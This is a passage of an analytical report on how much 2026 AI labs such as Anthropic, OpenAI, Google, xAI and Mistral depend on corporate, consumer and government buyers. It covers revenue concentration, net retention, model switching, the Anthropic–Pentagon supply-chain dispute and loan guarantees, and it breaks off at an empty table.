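Forecasts also don't consistently miss in one direction. Anthropic did better than the projections that leaked in May, while OpenAI's February forecast of its cash burn was far too low. An outsider who concluded from Anthropic's results that labs give investors cautious numbers would have been too optimistic about OpenAI.

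Anthropic and OpenAI also differ in how their cash flow compares with their losses. Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash over nine months in which it reported an operating loss, and it spent only $482 million on equipment in the first half of the year. OpenAI's cash burn for the last nine months of 2026 is on course to exceed its adjusted losses by about $9 billion, because it is paying early for hardware and computing. Outsiders will need a cash flow statement from OpenAI to tell how much of that gap was due to timing.

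## Measuring dependence on corporate buyers

A cash flow statement would show how fast OpenAI spends money, but not whether its customers will keep paying. Companies now provide most of the revenue at both OpenAI and Anthropic. To judge how easily that revenue could shrink, an outsider can look at the share of total revenue that companies provide, the share from the largest accounts, contract lengths, remaining performance obligations, and retention. Anthropic's prospectus has at least some information on each. OpenAI has disclosed little beyond the share that companies provide.

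### The share that companies pay

This measure shows whose budgets a lab relies on, but it depends on what counts as a corporate customer. According to Sacra, usage fees brought Anthropic $26.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or 79 percent of its revenue, and subscriptions brought in the rest. Kahn put the usage share at about 80 percent for the first half and described it all as spending by enterprise customers. Treating usage fees as corporate spending is accurate enough for most purposes, but a freelance programmer may also pay per token, and a law firm may buy fifty subscriptions. Rijo (2026) noted in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* that even Anthropic's count of its large accounts includes "prosumers", individuals who buy professional tools for themselves.

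In March, OpenAI said that enterprise customers provided more than 40 percent of its revenue. Kitson reported that Brockman said in November that business customers provided the bulk of revenue, and 吕 (2026) reported in *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备* that their share had passed half. OpenAI hasn't given an exact figure.

Net reporting also understates how much of the demand for OpenAI's models comes from companies. If companies provided half of the $50 billion run rate in September, or $25 billion, adding the $18 billion difference between the net and gross figures to both amounts would raise their share to 63 percent. The lower share is still the better guide to OpenAI's own exposure, because OpenAI reportedly stopped earning anything from Azure sales around April.

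### How much the largest accounts matter

Anthropic's five largest customers provided about 25 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and no customer provided more than 10 percent. Sacra adds that customers outside the top five provided 79 percent of third-quarter revenue, which leaves 21 percent for the top five. Their share in the first half must therefore have been roughly 29 percent. The top five spent more in the third quarter than before, but other customers' spending grew faster.

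Anthropic's revenue was much more concentrated in 2025. Two unnamed customers each provided 12 percent of that year's revenue, or about $550 million, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (2026), which cites Reuters. When Anthropic's run rate was around $4 billion, its top two customers accounted for about $1.2 billion of it, or 30 percent.

The prospectus also gives the number of customers by how much they spend, which puts rough limits on each group's total. More than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, for a total of $26.1 billion. About 10,000 of them paid less than $1 million each, so together they paid between $1 billion and $10 billion. The 1,900 larger ones must have paid the other $16.1 billion to $25.1 billion. The roughly 250 customers above $10 million paid at least about $10.8 billion, with $8.3 billion coming from the top five and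 at least $10 million from each of the others.

| Anthropic customers, by revenue in the year to September 2026 | Number | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million or more | about 250 | at least 30% |
| $1 million or more | over 1,900 | 46–71% |
| $100,000 or more | over 11,900 | 74% |
| Less than $100,000 | about 40 million | 26% |

The small customers paid an average of $19 a month, about the price of one Claude Pro subscription. Anthropic therefore depends more on the finance departments of a few thousand companies than on 40 million small customers.

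These figures don't show whether the large customers are likely to leave together. If 250 companies all use Claude to write software, a rival's better coding model could attract all of them in the same month. The risk would be lower with 250 accounts in different industries.

### What customers have promised to buy

Contract length shows how soon a customer can leave. Neither lab publishes an average length, but Kahn found in the prospectus that many of Anthropic's customers can reduce their use or end their contracts with little or no notice. Anthropic has been offering cheaper tokens to companies that accept non-cancelable, multi-year deals with a minimum spend. But the research firm Forrester told its clients in *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* to resist long-term contracts and plan to use several labs' models.

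Anthropic's contracts with its suppliers run longer than its contracts with its customers. One equipment lease alone will cost it about $125.2 billion over five years (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*), or about $25 billion a year.

Remaining performance obligations measure the dollar value of what customers have committed to buy. Anthropic's rose from $10.8 billion at the end of June to $13.8 billion at the end of September. But revenue rose faster, so the contracted amount fell from about 85 days of sales at the second quarter's pace to 75 days at the third quarter's. Even if customers owed all $13.8 billion within a year, it would cover about a fifth of Anthropic's computing bills due in that time.

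This measure understates future sales for a lab whose loyal customers pay as they go. A bank that has bought $2 million of tokens every month for two years, with no minimum commitment, adds nothing to the total. US accounting rules also let companies leave out contracts that last a year or less. The $13.8 billion is therefore a cautious estimate of future sales, but a fair one of what Anthropic could demand from customers who wanted to stop buying.

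### How retention can reach 900 percent

Net revenue retention compares what the same customers pay now and a year ago:

Retention = current revenue from last year's customers / those customers' revenue a year ago

Anthropic's revenue retention was about 900 percent in September 2026, meaning that customers from a year earlier now paid $9 for every $1 they had paid then. Usage pricing makes this possible because a customer's bill has no upper limit. Suppose a bank let 100 programmers try Claude Code last year for $50 a month each. If 300 of its programmers now use $150 of tokens a month each, the bank's monthly bill has risen from $5,000 to $45,000, which is a retention of 900 percent.

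Rijo puts Anthropic's revenue at $1.38 billion in the third quarter of 2025. A year later, quarterly revenue was about twelve times as high, at $17.0 billion. If the retention figure compares these two quarters, customers from the earlier quarter paid about $12.4 billion of the later total and new customers paid $4.5 billion, so most of the growth came from companies that already used Claude.

Net retention can hide the loss of many customers. If ten customers each paid $1 million last year, and this year two left, seven paid the same and one increased its spending to $83 million, net retention would be 900 percent. Gross retention, which ignores increases in spending, would be 80 percent.

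The rate can't last, because it would take Anthropic's sales from $68 billion a year to about $610 billion in one year and nearly $50 trillion in three, more than the entire US economy produces. Growth has already slowed. 虎嗅网 reports that Anthropic's run rate rose from $71 billion to $81 billion in October. If that monthly growth rate continued for a year, sales would grow almost fivefold, so retention would be below 500 percent even if all the growth came from existing customers.

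Before the filing, PitchBook estimated retention at 140 percent, with an upper limit of 170. Those figures would be excellent for an ordinary software company, but with sales up twelvefold, retention of 140 percent would mean that customers from a year earlier provided only about 11 percent of current revenue. An outsider could have seen from the growth rate that this was unlikely for a product that spreads from team to team inside a company.

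### Coding tools, clouds and start-ups

Much of the corporate spending is on software development. In the third quarter, users of Anthropic's enterprise plan who didn't use Claude Code cost their employers less than $75 a month on average, according to 虎嗅网. The top 5 percent of Claude Code users on the same plan cost about 20 times as much, or close to $1,500. OpenAI's programming tool, Codex, is also a key driver of OpenAI's business sales, according to Kitson.

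OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that weekly traffic on the company's model marketplace grew from 5.4 trillion tokens in early December 2025 to 250 trillion in late November 2026. Agents' share of tokens rose from 19 percent to 79 percent, partly because an agent may reread its own work dozens of times during one task. A company could cut some of that spending by making its agents reread less, without dismissing anyone or giving up AI.

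Large companies often buy AI through a cloud provider they already use. This helps a lab win customers, but it also makes those customers easier to lose, since the same provider usually sells rival models. OpenAI began selling ChatGPT Enterprise through Amazon's marketplace in November, so a company that buys Claude from Amazon can now buy from OpenAI there too.

Sales to other AI companies are probably the least secure. 凤凰网 reported that some investors guessed Anthropic's two biggest customers in 2025 were the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Nobody has confirmed this. Both tools offer several labs' models, and Cursor also built its own, Composer 2.5, from one of Moonshot's open-weight models. Cursor now belongs to SpaceX, which makes Grok, so if the guess is right, a competitor now owns one of Anthropic's largest customers in 2025.

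A lab can also drive such customers away by competing with them. Spellbook, a start-up that reviews contracts, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched Claude for Legal, according to a *Forbes* report cited by Sacra.

Start-ups may also be spending investors' money. If a start-up charges $20 for a subscription and pays Acme $25 for the tokens its subscriber uses, investors are covering at least $5 of that $25. When they stop, the start-up has to raise its price, use a cheaper model or close. No lab has published the share of its revenue that comes from customers like this, so an outsider can't tell how much a fall in venture funding would reduce a lab's revenue.

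### Whether companies get their money's worth

A company is more likely to keep paying for AI if it saves more than it costs, and surveys so far suggest that many companies can't show that it does. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported that the consultancy Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies and concluded that "the value didn't arrive". Forty percent had cut costs by less than 10 percent, but up to 60 percent could have cut them by 10 percent or more, which doesn't seem like failure. The survey also relied on companies' own reports and measured savings, so it would miss a company that used AI to sell more.

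*Firm Data on AI* (2026), by Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 percent of their firms used AI, but more than 80 percent reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by only 1.4 percent over the next three years. But for most of the three years before the survey, AI agents were weak or didn't exist.

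A more famous statistic, that 95 percent of organizations get no return from generative AI, comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), by MIT's Project NANDA. It is weaker evidence because it rests on interviews with 52 organizations, a survey of 153 managers and a review of public projects. The study also found that employees at most companies were using chatbots they had chosen themselves, and any benefit from those may not have appeared in their employers' accounts.

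Experiments avoid the problem of self-reported benefits. In 2025 the research organization METR gave 16 experienced programmers 246 real tasks and decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers took 19 percent longer with AI, yet believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. Their misjudgment is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time they save, though the slowdown itself is a poor guide to today's tools, which are far better. METR later tried to repeat the experiment and found signs of a speedup, but considered the results unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI. That reluctance suggests that employees would resist if a company took the tools away.

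Official surveys measure adoption, not spending or returns. The US Census Bureau found that about 9 percent of American businesses were using AI to produce goods or services in mid-2025, up from under 4 percent in autumn 2023. Eurostat put the rate at 20 percent in 2025 for European Union businesses with at least ten employees. Both rates are far below the 70 percent in *Firm Data on AI*, partly because the Census Bureau counts a two-person shop the same as a bank and asked a narrower question. Low adoption leaves labs with many potential customers. But three quarters of Anthropic's revenue comes from 11,900 accounts, so if a few hundred heavy users cut their spending, the loss could outweigh the gain from thousands of new small customers.

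Some companies have already cut back on AI spending. Forrester reported that some organizations had pulled back from Claude Code because of its cost. The PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes told Morningstar that Uber had "supposedly" reacted to a very large AI bill by deciding it was spending too much. The most extreme story came from a consultant who told Axios that a client had accidentally spent $500 million on Claude in a single month. That would be a third of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in early 2026, or 13 percent of its monthly average in the second quarter. The prospectus doesn't rule this out, because $500 million is well below 10 percent of nine months' revenue, which is $3.3 billion. But a secondhand story about an unnamed company is weak evidence. If the story is true, some of Anthropic's revenue came from a mistake that the customer won't repeat.

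Total spending held up despite these complaints, most of which date from around June. Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined revenue rose by about 48 percent between the second and third quarters, so companies that didn't set limits greatly outnumbered or outspent those that did. Mowshowitz blamed Anthropic's slower growth in that quarter on competition from OpenAI and dissatisfaction with some Claude models, and also mentioned a possible seasonal dip. OpenAI's faster growth in the same months supports the first explanation better than a general loss of interest in AI. But many companies set their budgets once a year, and the 2027 budgets will be a harder test of whether spending holds up.

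### How easily buyers switch

Companies may keep spending on AI but move their spending to another lab. On OpenRouter, spending shifted from one lab's models to another's three times in about three months. After GPT-6 Astra came out in September, OpenAI's models overtook Anthropic's in spending for the first time in about two and a half years, according to PlayGround.ru's *GPT-6 Astra помогла OpenAI впервые за 2,5 года обойти Anthropic*. Spending then moved back toward Anthropic, whose Claude Opus 5.5 had a 33.4 percent share in its fourth week, compared with GPT-6 Astra's 23.9 percent. On 30 November, Google's models passed Anthropic's for the first time in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026), though that was one day's result and may not last.

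The 5.9 percent share covers only GPT-6.2 Astra. If customers were still using the older GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI was doing better than that figure suggests. 凤凰网 also points out that replacing every model a large company uses has a cost, even though many companies already use several.

Price explains some of the movement. GPT-6 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.1 in one general test of ability at 40 percent of the cost per task. Opus 5.5 then did most tasks about as well as Fable 5.1 at 40 percent of the price per token. According to 虎嗅网, Google launched Gemini 4 Argon in October at a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's price for both input and output. Google designs its own AI chips and has profits from other businesses, so it can keep prices low for longer than OpenAI.

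A lab can also lose revenue to its own cheaper models. A customer who moves from Fable 5.1 to Opus 5.5 and uses the same number of tokens pays Anthropic 60 percent less. The customer would have to use two and a half times as many tokens for Anthropic to earn as much as before. Anthropic may still be right to offer the cheaper model, because the customer might otherwise have moved to OpenAI or Google.

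Chinese open-weight models make it even harder to keep prices up, because any cloud company can host them and compete on price. Moonshot released a very large one, Kimi K3, in July 2026. Sacra notes that American hosts such as Fireworks offer it on US servers and don't keep customers' data, which answers one of the main objections to using a Chinese model. Matt Rogers, who runs the appliance company Mill, told Axios that the risk of companies switching to cheaper models was "existential". That overstates the risk to a lab whose best model is clearly ahead, but many corporate tasks don't need the best model.

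The usual reply is that cheaper tokens lead people to use so many more that they spend more in total. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. Rolfes gave Morningstar an example from Vercel, a company that provides tools for building websites and resells access to Claude. In its July data, the average price per token fell 13.6 percent and the number of tokens rose 59 percent, so spending rose 37 percent:

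(1 − 0.136) × 1.59 = 1.37

Anthropic's own results also support this. Its revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters, even though price cuts reduced it by about $600 million, so greater use must have added about $6 billion. Use could also grow much further. 虎嗅网 reports that the median OpenAI researcher used AI agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices in October, which is more than a heavy Claude Code user costs an employer in a month. But OpenAI's researchers don't pay list prices, and few companies would pay that much for each employee.

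Lower prices may not have caused the growth, because agents were spreading at the same time and companies might have used nearly as many tokens at the old prices. Rolfes went too far in saying that Anthropic would "capture all of it", since some of the extra spending can go to Google or to a company that hosts Kimi. The Jevons paradox gives more reason to expect higher revenue for the AI industry than for any one lab, and it doesn't guarantee a profit for either.

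### Whether consumers could replace companies

OpenAI has a much larger consumer business to fall back on than Anthropic does. On 2 December it announced that ChatGPT had passed 100 million paying users, about twice the number in March. If companies provide at least half of its $50 billion run rate and advertising provides about $3 billion, subscriptions bring in no more than $22 billion, or roughly $18 a month from each paying user. That is close to the $20 monthly price of ChatGPT Plus, so the new count largely explains the consumer revenue that seemed too high in September.

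If companies halved their spending, OpenAI would need about 57 million more subscribers at the same price to replace the lost revenue. It added about 50 million between March and December, so it could do this in most of a year, but it was counting on new subscribers for growth. Even 200 million subscribers would bring in only $44 billion a year, about 42 percent of the revenue OpenAI forecasts for 2027.

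Subscribers are spread across millions of households, so losing any one matters little, but most can cancel at the end of the month. Their flat fees also don't grow with use. 虎嗅网 reports that Brockman told staff in early December to stop treating the number of users as the main goal and to prioritize work that would raise revenue soon.

Advertising could bring in money from people who don't subscribe. OpenAI introduced it in February 2026, although Altman had once called it a "last resort" (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). Annualized ad revenue rose from $1 billion in August to $2 billion, and then to $3 billion less than a month later. The last figure is based on a single day's revenue, about $8.2 million on Cyber Monday, one of the busiest days of the year for online shopping in America. An ordinary day in January may bring in much less.

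If advertising earned as much every day as it did on Cyber Monday, it would bring in about $3.30 a year from each of ChatGPT's roughly 900 million free users. Serving each of them costs about $3.20 a year, according to the estimate from June. That revenue would pay for the free version but leave almost nothing to replace lost corporate sales. Advertising would have to earn about five times its Cyber Monday level to make up the loss if corporate spending fell by half.

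Anthropic has less other revenue to fall back on if corporate buyers spend less. Its subscriptions brought in $6.9 billion in nine months, some of it from companies, and it has promised to keep Claude free of advertising. Subscription revenue would have to nearly quadruple to match what Anthropic now earns from usage.

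## Measuring dependence on government buyers

Governments buy the same models that companies do. Their purchases generally account for around 1 percent or less of the largest labs' revenue, although a $200 million defense contract gets more news coverage than most corporate sales. But a government can also forbid other organizations to buy from a lab, so an outsider measuring a lab's dependence on a government has to consider more than what that government spends.

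### Finding government sales

The US government publishes its contracts on USAspending.gov. A search should include the names of subsidiaries, such as OpenAI Public Sector LLC. A contract's ceiling is the most the government may spend under it, the obligation is what the government has legally committed so far, and the outlay is what it has paid. Press releases usually give the ceiling, which is weak evidence of sales. Defense contracts appear about 90 days late, and classified ones may never appear.

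Searching the database for Anthropic's name also misses sales made through other companies. If an agency uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, or inside software from the defense contractor Palantir, the record shows a payment to Amazon or Palantir. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026) reported that Figma, which makes design software, had also used Claude to build AI features for products it sells to federal agencies.

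A listed lab's accounts can put an upper limit on its sales to the federal government. US accounting rules treat the whole federal government as one customer, and Anthropic reported no customer above 10 percent of revenue for the first nine months of 2026. Its direct federal sales were therefore below $3.3 billion. They could have been much lower, and the limit may not cover sales through resellers.

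### What a $200 million contract brings in

In June and July 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's ran for two years, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The most it could bring in was therefore:

$200 million ÷ 2 = $100 million a year, or 2.2 percent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.59 billion

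The Pentagon paid Anthropic $2 million in 2025, according to contracting records cited in Bloomberg's *Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic’s AI Business* (2026). That was 0.04 percent of Anthropic's revenue that year. Even if the full amount covered only the second half of the year, the annual rate was just $4 million.

OpenAI's contract was similar. The Pentagon announced a ceiling of $200 million for about a year's work but committed just under $2 million at signing. The ceiling equals 1.5 percent of OpenAI's 2025 revenue, and the committed amount equals about 0.015 percent.

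The contract records understate Anthropic's defense business. In March 2026 its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, told a court that the company stood to lose more than $150 million of annual recurring revenue (the run rate of continuing contracts) from existing and expected Pentagon work. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* lists this figure with others from the same court filings. The $150 million is 75 times what the records show for 2025. Some of the difference is growth and contracts Anthropic had not yet signed, and much of the rest presumably came through partners, but Ramasamy's figure doesn't separate them.

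Ramasamy expected Anthropic's recurring revenue from the whole public sector to exceed $500 million in 2026. That amount would have been about 1 percent of the company's likely revenue for the year.

### The $1 offers

In August 2025 OpenAI offered ChatGPT to each federal agency for $1 for a year, and Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of government for $1. Google then charged 47 cents per agency, and xAI charged 42 cents. These deals brought in almost no revenue, but the labs presumably hoped that agencies would pay a normal price later, once civil servants were used to the products.

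Anthropic's offer ended in February 2026, when the government's purchasing agency suspended Claude on its AI platform. OpenAI's one-year offer was due to end in August, Google's at the end of 2026 and xAI's in March 2027. The Pentagon arranged to put Google's, xAI's and OpenAI's models on GenAI.mil, its internal AI service.

It isn't clear what agencies now pay for the models they got for $1, and there is no public total for federal spending on the labs, partly because so much of it goes through other companies. If the government replaced the $1 deals with full-price subscriptions, at $20 a month for each of its roughly 2 million civilian employees outside the postal service, it would pay about $480 million a year, or about 1 percent of OpenAI's run rate. Actual purchases can be far smaller, such as the State Department's first deal for Claude, which was worth $19,000 in February 2026.

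### Sales to other governments

Many "national partnerships" are memoranda of understanding, which usually don't oblige anyone to buy anything. OpenAI signed one with Britain in July 2025. Anthropic signed a three-year memorandum with Rwanda covering health, education and other public services, according to Crypto News Navigator, which gave no price. An outsider should count such an agreement as zero revenue until the government buys something.

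Even real purchases can be small. Estonia planned to start its national AI program for schools with about 20,000 pupils. At the full consumer price of $20 a month, which is more than schools normally pay, their subscriptions would bring OpenAI $4.8 million a year, or 0.01 percent of its run rate.

Other partnerships are mainly about computing. In the United Arab Emirates, the state-linked company G42 is building a large data center for OpenAI and its partners to operate. MGX, an Emirati state-backed fund, has also invested in OpenAI. The Emirates therefore matter to OpenAI more as a source of capital and electricity than as a buyer of ChatGPT.

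Mistral relies more on selling to governments, because some European officials want a supplier that Washington can't control. In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that lets the military and several public research bodies use Mistral's models on French-controlled infrastructure. A framework agreement sets the terms for later orders, so, like the ceiling on an American contract, it doesn't show how much Mistral will earn. Mistral also works with France's public employment agency, the government of Luxembourg and Singapore's defense agencies. Researchers can look for the value of its civilian contracts in TED, Europe's public tender database, but defense orders are often missing.

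### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

US intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI would make possible. The Pentagon held that no supplier should be able to veto lawful military operations.

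On 24 February 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Amodei three days to accept and threatened to designate Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" if he refused. That label is meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply the government. The judge in California later pointed out that using the act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security.

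Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies like the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and also declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Within about a week the Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and several other agencies had stopped using Claude. The Pentagon canceled its contracts with Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude.

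The formal designation was much narrower than Hegseth's announcement. Anthropic told customers on 5 March that the designation covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. A company that made aircraft parts for the military could still use Claude in its accounts department.

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because the Pentagon had relied on two laws, and it got opposite results:

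| | Federal court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A procurement law on sabotage by an "adversary" | A 2018 law that covers "any person" |
| Early ruling | Blocked the government's actions, 26 March | Refused to pause the designation, 8 April |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 2–1, 25 September |

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for publicly criticizing it. The court also found that Anthropic had no way to alter or shut down a model already running on military systems. The ruling covers the first designation, Trump's order to the agencies, and Hegseth's ban on contractors.

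Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains how the appeals court reached a different result. The majority read the 2018 law to cover anyone who might "manipulate" a product so that it stopped working, whatever their motives. Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon can't use an old version forever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered only deception, and Anthropic had been open about its restrictions. She warned that the company replacing Anthropic would also have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk a designation.

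The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. It can't stop contractors from using Claude for other work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. By mid-June, the Pentagon said it had already moved at least two thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026).

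### A customer, or a power over other customers?

Anthropic's court filings give the best available evidence of how much a lab depends on government buyers. *Anthropic takes US government to court*, in The Times of India, quotes estimates by Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, of the damage under two readings of the ban. If customers stopped using Claude only in work for the Pentagon, hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue would be at risk. If many of them decided that any dealings with Anthropic could put their government contracts at risk, the loss could reach "multiple billions". Defense contractors and similar companies might cut their spending by 50 to 100 percent. By this estimate, Anthropic could lose perhaps ten times as much from the government's influence over other buyers as from losing Pentagon work alone.

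Some private customers did hesitate. Anthropic's commercial chief, Paul Smith, described disrupted negotiations worth about $180 million with financial institutions, a paused $15 million contract, and a financial technology company that cut its contract from $10 million to $5 million. Together these come to about $200 million, more than the $150 million of recurring Pentagon revenue. Anthropic also lost more than $100 million in expected sales when another customer switched to a rival model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. But the disrupted negotiations may still have led to sales, and Smith had good reason to list the worst cases.

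Rao's figures are also imprecise. He swore that Anthropic had earned more than $5 billion since it began selling its models, but the growth formula gives about $6.8 billion in revenue since the start of 2025 alone. His figure of "multiple billions" is even vaguer.

Anthropic's total sales kept rising through its dispute with the Pentagon. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Nears $20 Billion Revenue Run Rate Amid Pentagon Feud* (2026) put its run rate at about $14 billion in mid-February and above $19 billion by 3 March. In April it passed $30 billion, and the number of customers spending at least $1 million a year had more than doubled since February, Quartz reported. The dispute may also have attracted some consumers. On the weekend when OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal, Claude downloads rose 51 percent, and ChatGPT uninstalls rose 295 percent in a day. One weekend's figures are weak evidence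 of lasting sales, and ChatGPT's paying users have since roughly doubled.

The broad ban lasted only 27 days before the California court blocked it, so the growth doesn't prove that Rao was wrong. Nobody knows how customers would have behaved if the ban had lasted a year. Sales might also have grown faster without the dispute.

Hegseth's wording could have done even more damage through suppliers. Taken literally, it would have stopped Nvidia from selling chips to Anthropic, as Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) pointed out. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply Anthropic's computing and sell Claude to their own customers, also work for the military. Without them, Anthropic couldn't have served the customers who wanted to stay. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, told Bloomberg that barring Anthropic from working with the Pentagon's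 contractors would be "a death blow", though he thought Hegseth's legal authority was quite narrow.

The government matters to Anthropic mainly through its power over other companies, and the damage depends on how much of that power the courts let it use. But Anthropic warned investors in October that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra contractual protections, however the lawsuits end (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

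### Permits, export rules and guarantees

Apart from sales, labs also depend on government decisions about their data centers, which need permits and a connection to the power grid, often from state and local authorities as well as Washington. By Cape Fear Advisors' figures, a gigawatt of computing on a five-year contract is worth about $10 billion to $19 billion a year. A six-month permit delay would therefore hold up $5 billion to $9 billion of computing, at least ten times what Anthropic expected to sell to the public sector in 2026. In July 2025 Trump signed an order to speed up permits for large data centers and open federal land to them.

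Export rules can stop a lab from selling its product at all. Fortune reported that an export order took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline in June 2026. Anthropic's revenue averaged $127 million a day that quarter. If those two models had brought in a quarter of that, a week offline would have cost about $220 million, more than the annual Pentagon revenue that Ramasamy expected to lose. Anthropic was selling a successor, Fable 5.1, by the autumn. Export rules also affect where labs can build, since the Emirati data center needs American permission to import Nvidia's chips.

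Anthropic also chose, for security reasons, to cut off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party, giving up several hundred million dollars of revenue. That loss is similar to the narrow estimate of what it could lose from the Pentagon dispute.

Governments can also make borrowing cheaper. In November 2025 the Department of Energy lent the power company Constellation $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, whose electricity Microsoft has agreed to buy. With a loan guarantee, another lender provides the money and the government promises to repay that lender if the borrower can't.

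Suppose Acme wants to build a $10 billion data center. Without a government guarantee, banks might lend 60 percent of the cost at 9 percent interest, so Acme would have to find $4 billion itself and pay $540 million a year in interest. With a guarantee, they might lend 80 percent at 5 percent, so Acme would need only $2 billion and pay $400 million a year in interest. If Acme failed before repaying anything and the building sold for $5 billion, taxpayers would owe the banks the other $3 billion.

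At a *Wall Street Journal* event on 5 November 2025, Friar suggested that the government might "backstop" OpenAI's borrowing for chips, which would make the loans cheaper and let the company borrow more against each dollar of its own. After an outcry, she wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop for its infrastructure commitments. The next day David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout, arguing that other labs would replace one that failed. Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers.

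Critics pointed to a letter that OpenAI had sent the White House nine days before Friar spoke. In it, OpenAI asked the government to extend a 35 percent tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers, servers and electrical equipment, and proposed grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers. Altman argued that helping American factories was different from guaranteeing OpenAI's debts. He had a point, since a guarantee for a company that makes transformers wouldn't pay OpenAI's bills if OpenAI ran out of money. But the tax credit would help OpenAI fairly directly, by making the data centers it rents cheaper to build. If all of Acme's $10 billion data center qualified, the credit would be worth $3.5 billion, about seven times what OpenAI would earn in a year from selling a $20 subscription to every federal civilian employee.

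### How much each lab depends on government sales

The claim that AI labs depend on government buyers is wrong for the largest ones, at least as far as sales go:

| Lab | Government sales | Compared with total sales |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Over $500 million a year expected for 2026, before the ban | About 1% of likely 2026 revenue |
| OpenAI | One defense contract of up to $200 million | At most 1.5% of 2025 revenue |
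| Google | One defense contract of up to $200 million | Less than 0.1% of its parent Alphabet's revenue |
| xAI | One defense contract of up to $200 million | Perhaps 6% of sales, excluding advertising and rented computing |
| Mistral | No total available | Possibly a large share |

The figures for OpenAI, Google and xAI cover only the 2025 defense contracts, so their total government sales could be higher. But government sales would have to reach $2.5 billion a year to make up even 5 percent of OpenAI's current run rate, which would take more than twelve contracts that each paid $200 million a year. Google sells governments far more in cloud services than in AI models, and losing the defense contract would barely affect its finances.

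xAI's share is higher because its own sales are small. The estimate assumes that the contract pays $100 million a year, and compares that with the roughly $0.4 billion that Grok and X subscriptions brought in during the quarter to June. If xAI's contract paid as little as Anthropic's did in 2025, the share would be close to zero. Its parent, SpaceX, depends on governments much more, because NASA and the military buy its rocket launches.

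Mistral is the lab most likely to depend on government buyers. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told the *Financial Times* in February 2026 that its revenue run rate had passed $400 million. A contract paying $100 million a year would have been a quarter of that, compared with 0.2 percent of Anthropic's likely 2026 revenue. Mistral also sells to large companies, and its sales have probably grown since February, so governments may account for only a modest share of its revenue. But Mistral appeals to those companies partly because it is a European supplier that governments trust, so losing the French state's business would also make it less attractive to them.

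## Calculating what a slowdown in sales does to a lab

Governments buy so little from the largest labs that a damaging slowdown would have to come from companies and consumers. Whoever cuts back, the effect on a lab's cash follows from one equation:

Yearly burn = serving costs + all other cash spending − revenue

Serving costs, mostly for inference, are separate because they may fall when customers buy less, while most other spending doesn't.

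### The equation on a lab of OpenAI's size

Suppose Acme has grown to $50 billion in annual sales, about OpenAI's current run rate. It spends $25 billion serving customers and $65 billion on everything else, so it burns $40 billion a year.

That burn matches OpenAI's forecast for 2027. The split between $25 billion and $65 billion is an assumption, but a reasonable one, because OpenAI's projections for 2026 imply that inference will cost 47 percent of revenue. OpenAI expects to burn $40 billion with much higher sales, so Acme is a simplified lab, not a forecast of OpenAI's finances in 2027.

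| Acme's year, $ billion | Revenue | Serving costs | Other spending | Burn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
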